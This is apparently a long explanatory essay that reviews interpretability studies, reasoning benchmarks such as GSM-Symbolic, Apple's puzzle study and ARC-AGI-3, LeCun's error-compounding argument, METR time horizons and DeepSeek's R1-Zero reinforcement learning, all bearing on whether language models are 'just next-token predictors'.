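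When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. This is a small, clear example of Yudkowsky's argument that a system trained to predict people will sound human however it works inside.

### Where to break a line

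*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a task that matters only for predicting text, unlike the rhymes and sums people ask chatbots for. Computer code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model reading them has to predict where each line ends. A person can easily see this, but a model receives only a sequence of numbers standing for tokens, which don't show how long each token is on the page.

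In one of the study's examples, the lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current line already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. That would bring the line to 52, so the correct next token is a line break. To predict this, the model has to estimate the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, work out how many are left, and compare that with the length of a word it hasn't yet written. Claude 3.5 Haiku could do this for every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters, and was reliable by the third line.

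Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the character count as a position on a twisting curve that takes up only about six dimensions of its activations. The line width has a similar curve. The model compares the two using attention heads, which match the current token against earlier ones and bring information forward from those that match. Certain heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, so the match is strongest when the count is just short of the width. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate the space left more precisely than any single head could.

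The curve is useful because two positions on it match best when they coincide. If the model had stored the count and the width as plain quantities along a straight line, matching them would amount to multiplying them. The product would keep growing as the line of text got longer, with no peak to signal that the edge was near.

The interventions gave the expected results. Erasing the part of the activations that held the count made predictions much worse at line breaks and hardly changed them elsewhere. Replacing the stored count of 42 with other values changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line. The researchers also found strings of characters that disrupt the count, much as an optical illusion misleads the eye.

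*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small network as it learned to predict line breaks. Early in training, erasing the counting part of the activations had no effect. The curve formed at about the time the network's predictions became accurate, and from then on erasing that part did have an effect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested openly available models and found that size alone doesn't determine whether a model is good at this task.

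The training text does not state how many characters each line has. The model computes that number because the next token depends on it, which is the kind of thing Sutskever had predicted. Scott Alexander later used the study in the dispute over the phrase "next-token predictor". The study is strong evidence about a narrow skill, but how a model tracks line length has little to do with whether it can follow a legal argument.

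### What fluent text doesn't need

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and others looked for the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. They called this set the J-space. The model can use its contents for many purposes. According to Anthropic, once "France" appears there, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. Interventions showed that the model relies on these representations for some tasks, including intermediate reasoning steps that it doesn't write out.

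When the researchers stopped the model from using its J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation, speak fluently and grammatically, and recall simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This gives critics some support, since most of what a language model does apparently doesn't draw on its most flexible machinery, and the part that makes it sound intelligent is not the part that reasons. Andrew Gelman had noticed a similar division in his own talk. A fluent answer may therefore involve very little reasoning, but the same model may reason when a task requires it.

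### A street map that didn't hold together

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argued that a network can pass the usual tests and still have a poor model of its world. Its first example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A high rate of legal moves is therefore weak evidence of a good world model unless legal moves are hard to find.

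They proposed two stricter tests, which look at whole continuations instead of a single next step. If two routes through a city end at the same corner, a network with a coherent map should treat the same onward routes as possible after either one. If the routes end at different corners, the network should be able to tell them apart, because some onward route will be possible from one corner but not the other.

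They chose Manhattan as a world with a known map and used records of taxi rides there. Their data included 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They turned journeys between pick-up and drop-off points into lists of turns and trained networks to predict the next turn. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after the distances were slightly altered, and some from random routes. The networks gave a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest path. A probe also seemed to find the taxi's location in the networks' activations.

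Yet they did badly on the stricter tests. The street maps that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from each network's output had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers passing over other streets. The networks' route-finding also broke down when the researchers forced detours. Their Othello networks could also do well on some tasks but fall far short on these tests.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the taxi networks. Their findings depended heavily on each network's training data.

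| Training routes | Intersections read reliably from activations | Streets read correctly | Test rides with no illegal turn | Rides that arrive despite forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, distances altered | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The two networks trained on shortest routes lacked a good map. One was smaller than the network trained on random routes, but the other was the same size, so size doesn't explain why their maps were worse. Shortest routes may contain little information about the streets that efficient drivers avoid.

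The network that learned from random wandering had an accurate map, but its routes still sometimes went through buildings. Beckmann and colleagues showed that it used the map. In 200 tests they edited the taxi's position in the network's activations, and in 93% the network gave the correct turn for the new position. It never gave that turn without the edit. A separate part of the network worked as a compass pointing towards the destination.

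The errors occurred because the network has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can overpower it, and the network then predicts a turn that is legal there instead. This happened mostly on rides that had gone on for a long time and were still far from their destination. Such rides are very rare in the training data, but forced detours produce them. Continually strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of rides that arrived despite detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

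They also disputed one of the stricter tests. In 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same corner, the network had located the taxi correctly every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, in the long and unusual rides that the test produced. So part of the original evidence for an incoherent map was evidence of unreliable navigation. The difference matters little to a passenger, but it bears on what prediction teaches a network.

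### Planets without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of co-authors asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law behind them. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two bodies as

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Given the masses and distances, this one formula covers every pair of planets and stars.

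The researchers reasoned that a network's assumptions show most clearly when it has to extrapolate from little information, because many answers then fit the data. They gave the trained network small amounts of data about a new task and looked at how it filled in the rest. If it had come to rely on Newtonian mechanics, its predictions should have tended to fit the force law. The network predicted trajectories very accurately but showed no such tendency. When the researchers searched for the formula that best matched its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

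Good predictions can be useful even without the law that explains them. Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. But Kepler's ellipses aren't enough to send a probe to the Moon, and anyone who hoped a network would discover physics by predicting data has reason to be disappointed by this one. The study also found that networks that did better on its extrapolation test did better when trained further on new tasks that depend on the same laws, so failing to learn the law has practical consequences.

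The result fits poorly with the strongest reading of Sutskever's argument, in which better prediction brings a network ever closer to the process that produced the data. It is consistent with the objection to Yudkowsky that training leads a network to whatever lowers the loss most easily. A patchwork of local approximations may predict nearly as well as the true law over the range of orbits in the training data.

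### What an internal model settles

These findings contradict the general claim that a language model only stitches together pieces of its training text, though the mechanism claim is still accurate as a description of the output. Othello-GPT chose suitable moves for boards that no game can reach, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same piece of internal arithmetic to compute a sum and to work out the date of a journal. A critic can still hold that stitching accounts for most of what a chatbot writes, but that claim about proportions needs its own evidence.

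The understanding claim depends more on definitions. Beckmann and colleagues cite philosophers who have proposed that a system represents something when its inner structure matches the thing's structure and the system uses that match. By that standard, the network trained on random wandering represents Manhattan. Anyone who accepts Piantadosi and Hill's account of meaning as relations among concepts should count this as relevant evidence. Under Bender and Koller's definition, it is not evidence of understanding, because the network has had no contact with a street and the same lists of turns could describe a city that doesn't exist.

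Marcus's version of the claim is easier to test. He held that these systems don't keep track of the things their sentences describe, and in Othello, at least, a network does. But board games and street grids are unusually favourable cases. They have fixed rules and a limited number of states, researchers know the right answer for every position, and Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games and nothing else. Nobody has comparable answers for a fictional character's motives or the course of an illness, so it is much harder to find out whether a model that can discuss them has a similar internal representation of them.

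Even where researchers find an internal model, "it has a world model" can describe things as different as the taxi network's nearly complete map and Othello-GPT's collection of rules about single squares. The phrase also leaves out how well a network uses its internal model. Nearly all of the taxi network's turns were legal, but it went wrong mainly in situations that were rare in training, such as detours. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model therefore has to test it on the task in question, including unusual cases.

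## 2023 to 2026: tests meant to separate reasoning from recall

Language models are hard to test because their training data, which includes textbooks, exam papers and worked solutions, may already contain the answers. A correct answer may show that the model can solve the problem, or only that it is reproducing a solution from its training data. Researchers call the leak of test questions into training data "contamination". Outsiders can seldom check for it, since most companies don't publish their training data.

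To separate reasoning from recall, testers can alter a familiar problem so that the memorised answer is wrong, or invent problems that nobody has published. Since 2023 critics have used both kinds of test to support the ceiling claim, and newer models have then done better on most of these tests.

### Ciphers and likely sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues used the mechanism claim to predict what mistakes language models would make. They reasoned that a system trained to predict web text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They compared this effect of training to human back pain, which biologists blame partly on a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

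One test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 12 is no harder than undoing a shift of 13, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in web text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

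GPT-4's accuracy depended on the hidden sentence as well as the cipher. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

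The description "next-word predictor" was useful here because it predicted failures that nobody would expect from a person who knew the method. But recall alone doesn't explain the results, since GPT-4 still decoded some unlikely word sequences, which are by definition rare in the training text. It seems to have partly learned the procedure and filled the gaps with whatever sounded natural.

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Its accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, 99.9% of the time. The gap between common and rare tasks came back when the tasks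 got harder, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. So training for reasoning made the model much better but did not remove its bias toward likely text.

### School problems with the details changed

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems that developers often use to advertise their models. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions, which need the same steps as the originals. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and a version with an added statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

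The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In the best-known question with an irrelevant statement, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models try to replicate the reasoning steps in their training data and don't reason in the strict sense.

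The evidence from changed names and numbers is weaker than it looked. A model that is right 85% of the time could easily score three or four points higher or lower on a set of 100 questions by luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their result is not statistically significant under the assumptions other researchers prefer. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) ran 20 of the models again with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and only eight showed a significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which they found explained half of the remaining cases. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop when the researchers reworded the prompt in any of four ways.

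Długosz and colleagues didn't re-examine the irrelevant statements, where the drops are far too large for luck to explain. Some of the drops may have an innocent explanation. School problems rarely include a number the pupil doesn't need, so a model that has read thousands of them might, like a pupil, look for a use for every number. But that is a habit learned from the training text, which is what the critics allege, and someone who gives a model a real invoice full of irrelevant figures will get wrong totals. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question without the distraction mostly didn't help. No model in the table is newer than o1-preview, from September 2024, which already did much better than the small models that produced the study's most dramatic figures.

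### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 several of the same researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained to reason at length. They no longer trusted exams because the models did worse on the 2025 questions from a well-known American mathematics competition than on the 2024 ones, although human contestants had done better in 2025. The older questions had perhaps leaked into the training data.

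They chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

moves = 2ⁿ − 1

so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers asked for the full list of moves, ran each puzzle size 25 times with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and had a program check every move.

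Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without extended reasoning, such as the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of increasing size. Extended reasoning brought no benefit on easy puzzles and a clear benefit on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model failed almost every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong after about four in a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger river crossings because these are rare on the web, which would mean the models were relying heavily on recall.

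Critics of the study made two objections. The study's first version included towers so tall that the models couldn't have written out the answer. A 15-disk tower takes 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move in a 64,000-token answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did very well when asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution. The study also included river crossings that have no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out, so no model could pass them.

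Shojaee and colleagues dropped both sets of cases from a revised version. They call the larger river crossings, which were impossible to solve, "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". But they were right that the main result didn't depend on those cases. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before they could run out of tokens. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues let a model make one move at a time and look at the resulting position, so it didn't need to write a long answer. It still failed at the same sizes.

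The request for a program doesn't settle much either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could produce the program from memory. Together, the two results show that the models knew the method but couldn't carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps. That is a real limitation, but it falls well short of showing that their reasoning is an illusion, since most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without a board.

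Newer models can solve harder puzzles before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on nine puzzles of increasing difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple had tested, typically failed between the first and third levels on the harder kinds of puzzle, while GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth level on most puzzles before it got worse. The Tower of Hanoi was among the puzzles on which models got furthest. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro did better than conventional planning programs on problems related to block stacking, and its reasoning grew in step with the length of the plan. In Apple's 2025 tests, by contrast, models cut their reasoning short as the puzzles got harder. All models still fail on large enough puzzles, but the size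 at which they fail has risen so much in a year that it is hard to call any particular size a fundamental barrier.

### Whether small errors must add up

Yann LeCun of Meta had offered a reason to expect such failures in any system that writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off every correct path. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

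P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun accepts that training can reduce *e* but says that it can't remove the problem, and that longer answers will therefore always fail in the end. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making this argument in September 2025. "Auto-regressive" means that the model produces each new token based on the ones it has already written.

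The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that a token is equally likely to be wrong wherever it comes, and irreparable, so that an answer that goes wrong never recovers. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), the algebra is correct but may not describe the systems people actually run.

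*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replaces the single error rate with two. On this account a small number *k* of key tokens decide whether the answer holds together, and the rest are nearly safe:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has ten key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and each of the other tokens has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The answer is correct about 90% of the time, compared with 0.004% under LeCun's assumptions. Answers still fail eventually as they get longer, but the chance of failure depends mainly on how many key tokens they contain.

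Dropping the assumption that errors can't be corrected changes the result more. If a model goes wrong at 1% of steps but then has a 10% chance of correcting itself at each later step, its chance of being right levels off at about 91% over a long run. Models do sometimes correct themselves. Shojaee and colleagues found that on puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude usually tried wrong solutions in its reasoning before reaching the correct one. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong answer and used its remaining tokens on that answer, much as LeCun's argument assumes.

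The Tower of Hanoi results also show that the errors weren't independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. If it completed those 31 moves 95% of the time, its error rate was under 0.2% per move, and at that rate it would solve the eight-disk puzzle about two times in three. In fact, it was already failing at eight disks. Each move was more likely to go wrong in a harder puzzle, even though the rule for choosing the move was the same. DeepSeek-R1, another of the models, failed slightly earlier when the researchers set its temperature to zero, so the failures weren't simply due to random sampling. Su and colleagues found that a model's moves increasingly differed from both the best strategy and random play as the puzzles grew, which suggests that it was consistently following some wrong pattern. LeCun's formula therefore predicts the decline but gives the wrong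 reason for it.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that training on the next token can avoid growing errors entirely if the model can represent the true process that generates the text. The proof shows that writing one token at a time isn't enough to cause growing errors, but it doesn't show that real models avoid them, because no real model meets that condition exactly.

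### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured something close to the subject of LeCun's argument. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

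If a model failed at a constant rate, as LeCun's formula assumes, a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes would mean an 18% chance of failure in each minute of human-length work, and a horizon of 214 minutes would mean about 0.3%. On that assumption, the error rate fell more than fiftyfold between GPT-4's release and GPT-5's in August 2025. The formula is consistent with this drop because it allows *e* to shrink, but it then implies only that every system fails at some length, as people do, and no longer predicts that the length will be short. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

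METR measures horizons at a 50% success rate, which is far too low for most work. Its tasks also have a clear test of success, unlike much of the work people do. METR says it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The latest models exceed that limit, so the tasks can't show how fast these models are still improving.

### ARC-AGI, a test designed to defeat memory

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that show a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from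 puzzle to puzzle and draw on things that nearly everyone learns early, such as counting and recognising objects. The puzzles used for scoring aren't published.

GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, which fitted the ceiling claim well. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. By 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98%, at 52 cents per puzzle. By then Chollet and his colleagues had written a harder version, and in March 2026 they added a third, made of small video games. ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game, but the best AI score at its release was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

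ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the model the state of the game and sends its moves back. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window. In the table, reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

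| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's scores more than the effort setting did, and runs in OpenAI's harness cost less at every setting. With no reasoning effort, Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including TNW's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, when it was puzzled that Sol, which it credits with solving an open problem in mathematics, did so badly on simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled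 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled the scores. With those settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model got past the first on the official leaderboard. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but Strands Agents makes the harness.

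The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Neither harness contains anything about the games, so the gap between the scores comes from memory during play and is not evidence that Astra had memorised the answers. A critic can fairly credit the 99.9% to the model and its software together, but the lower score is also far higher than critics of GPT-4o had reason to expect on games built to be unfamiliar.

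ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more moves than people. It compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. In OpenAI's harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra kept notes on the positions of objects and the rules of each game in a compact shorthand it invented. These notes look a good deal like the internal models that researchers had found in networks trained on Othello, except that Astra wrote its model down and had never trained on the games it was playing. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra a general intelligence because the games, unlike most real situations, have fixed rules and definite goals.

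### Where critics still have a case

Critics who say that language models can't reason have had to keep changing the evidence they cite, but those who say that the models are unreliable in odd ways have not. Ability in one task remains a poor guide to ability in a similar one. In an extreme case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a hundred correct moves in one puzzle and four in another. GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with simple games is a recent example. Długosz and colleagues found different weaknesses among the eight models whose scores changed significantly on the altered school problems. Some seemed to lose track of which number belonged to which object, and others had trouble with the arithmetic. With these models, it is unsafe to make the usual assumption that anyone who can do something difficult can also do similar but easier things.

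Contamination also remains a problem. Keeping the ARC puzzles unpublished stops a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on thousands of puzzles of the same kind, which would be buying skill in Chollet's sense. It is unclear how much of the rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores came from such training. The objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, which was only six months old when Astra played it, though companies had good reason to train their models on similar games.

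The tests are least informative about fabricated facts, since a model could score 100% on every test in this section and still invent a reference. A cipher, a sum about kiwis or a puzzle with disks contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a question about a court case or a medical study depends on information the model may not have. Pretraining rewards a plausible guess in that situation, and GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse shows how natural a guess can sound. LeCun's claim, quoted by PPC Land, that language models "cannot be made factual" goes further than the evidence, because later training can reward a model for admitting ignorance, and a system with web access can look things up.

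## 2025 and 2026: reinforcement learning and the quarrel over the phrase "next-token predictor"

OpenAI trained o1-preview and o3 with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Both did much better than earlier models on ciphers and grid puzzles, but OpenAI disclosed little about its method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method, along with an experiment that isolates fairly well what such training adds to pretraining. Writers spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing over whether "next-token predictor" was still a fair name for models trained this way.

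### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The company skipped instruction tuning, the usual next stage, and went straight to reinforcement learning because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

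Each training step used 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. The software placed each question in a short template about a user who asks something and an assistant who reasons first and then answers, with markers around the reasoning and the answer. The model continued each text 16 times at a sampling temperature of 1, so the attempts differed. A program then compared the final answers to mathematics problems with the known ones and ran the code for programming problems on test cases. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly. No person or other model graded the reasoning.

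The software then calculated how much better or worse each attempt had done than the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 each, while the others earn 0, ignoring the reward for the markers. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. A sound line of algebra in a failed attempt therefore becomes less probable along with the mistake that followed it, and training distinguishes the two only over many attempts. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

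DeepSeek also limited how much a single step could change the model, and slightly penalised the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. But DeepSeek replaced that earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way from where it began over the whole run.

The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Before the run, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils. Afterwards it solved 77.9%. When the model tried each problem 16 times and the software took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%, far above the average human contestant. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) replaces the 77.9% with 71.0%, which dates from before DeepSeek revised its paper.) These scores call for some caution because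 *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, describes the training questions as coming from unknown sources, so outsiders can't check how closely some of them resembled the exam.

R1-Zero's attempts also grew longer as training went on, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. In one, an intermediate version of the model had squared both sides of an equation and worked through several lines when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started over. DeepSeek hadn't trained the model on examples of this. It rewarded correct answers, and attempts in which the model checked its work were presumably correct more often.

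### Which text the model learns from

During pretraining, the slope of the loss for the true next token's score is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. In R1-Zero's training, leaving aside the limits on each step, the slope for each token's score is

slope = advantage × (*p* − 1)

*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) sets out pretraining and R1-Zero's training as short programs, and the step that makes a token more likely is almost identical in both. In pretraining the token comes from an existing text, whereas in R1-Zero's training it comes from the model's own attempt and becomes more probable only if that attempt did better than the others.

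This weakens the version of the ceiling claim in which a model can at best equal the people who wrote its text, since R1-Zero's last 10,400 steps had no human text as their target. But reinforcement learning still needs plausible attempts from which to select the good ones, and DeepSeek says the base model can produce them because its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text contained answers that OpenAI's models had written.

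Other researchers have reported that models with this kind of training beat their base models on a first attempt, but that the base models overtake them when both can make many attempts. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on the reasoning. This finding supports the critics, but less than it may seem to. A base model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100, but someone still has to recognise the correct answer. Selection can also accumulate, because each round of training draws its attempts from a model that earlier rounds have changed. Dog breeders similarly produced, over many generations, breeds that no wolf could have given birth to. How far this goes presumably depends on how long developers keep training.

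R1-Zero's reasoning had already moved somewhat away from ordinary writing. It was hard to read, and it mixed English and Chinese in the same passage because, according to DeepSeek, the pretraining text contained both languages. To make the finished product, R1, the company added example conversations, ratings of helpfulness and safety, and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the reasoning more like human writing but slightly lowered the model's performance.

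By December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had written a review, quoted by Willison (2025), that described reinforcement learning on checkable problems as that year's major new stage of training.

### Harper, Adler and Piper

In June 2025 *The Atlantic* published Tyler Austin Harper's article "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works". Harper wrote that language models produce text without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". He concluded from this that they don't, can't and never will understand anything. The blogger jsr6720 quoted the sentence about guesses in *ai and the man behind the curtain* and called it an oversimplification that still captures the essential point.

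Part of Harper's complaint doesn't depend on how the models work. Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* reprints a passage in which he attacks Mark Zuckerberg for promising that Facebook would make friendship flourish and then offering AI friends to replace the ones people had lost. A program that keeps lonely people company for profit could harm them whether or not it understood them.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, stated the opposing view in the title of an essay, "AI isn't 'just predicting the next word' anymore". "Anymore" implies that the description was once accurate, and people who agree with Adler differ on when that changed. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* dates the change to ChatGPT, whose training already went beyond predicting internet text. McGoldrick gives more weight to later training on checkable problems.

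The journalist Kelsey Piper answered Harper in 2026, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She called the next-word description "highbrow misinformation", a term the philosopher Joseph Heath had coined for claims that are seldom technically false but mislead educated readers. To show what a pure text predictor does, she installed the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued with a fragment about "the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", though no president had resigned by 1880. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of the text and went on about a Mrs. Taylor who had buried an old question among her documents. A chatbot given the same request tried to follow it and wrote a poem, though not a good one, about Rutherford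 B. Hayes, who was president that year.

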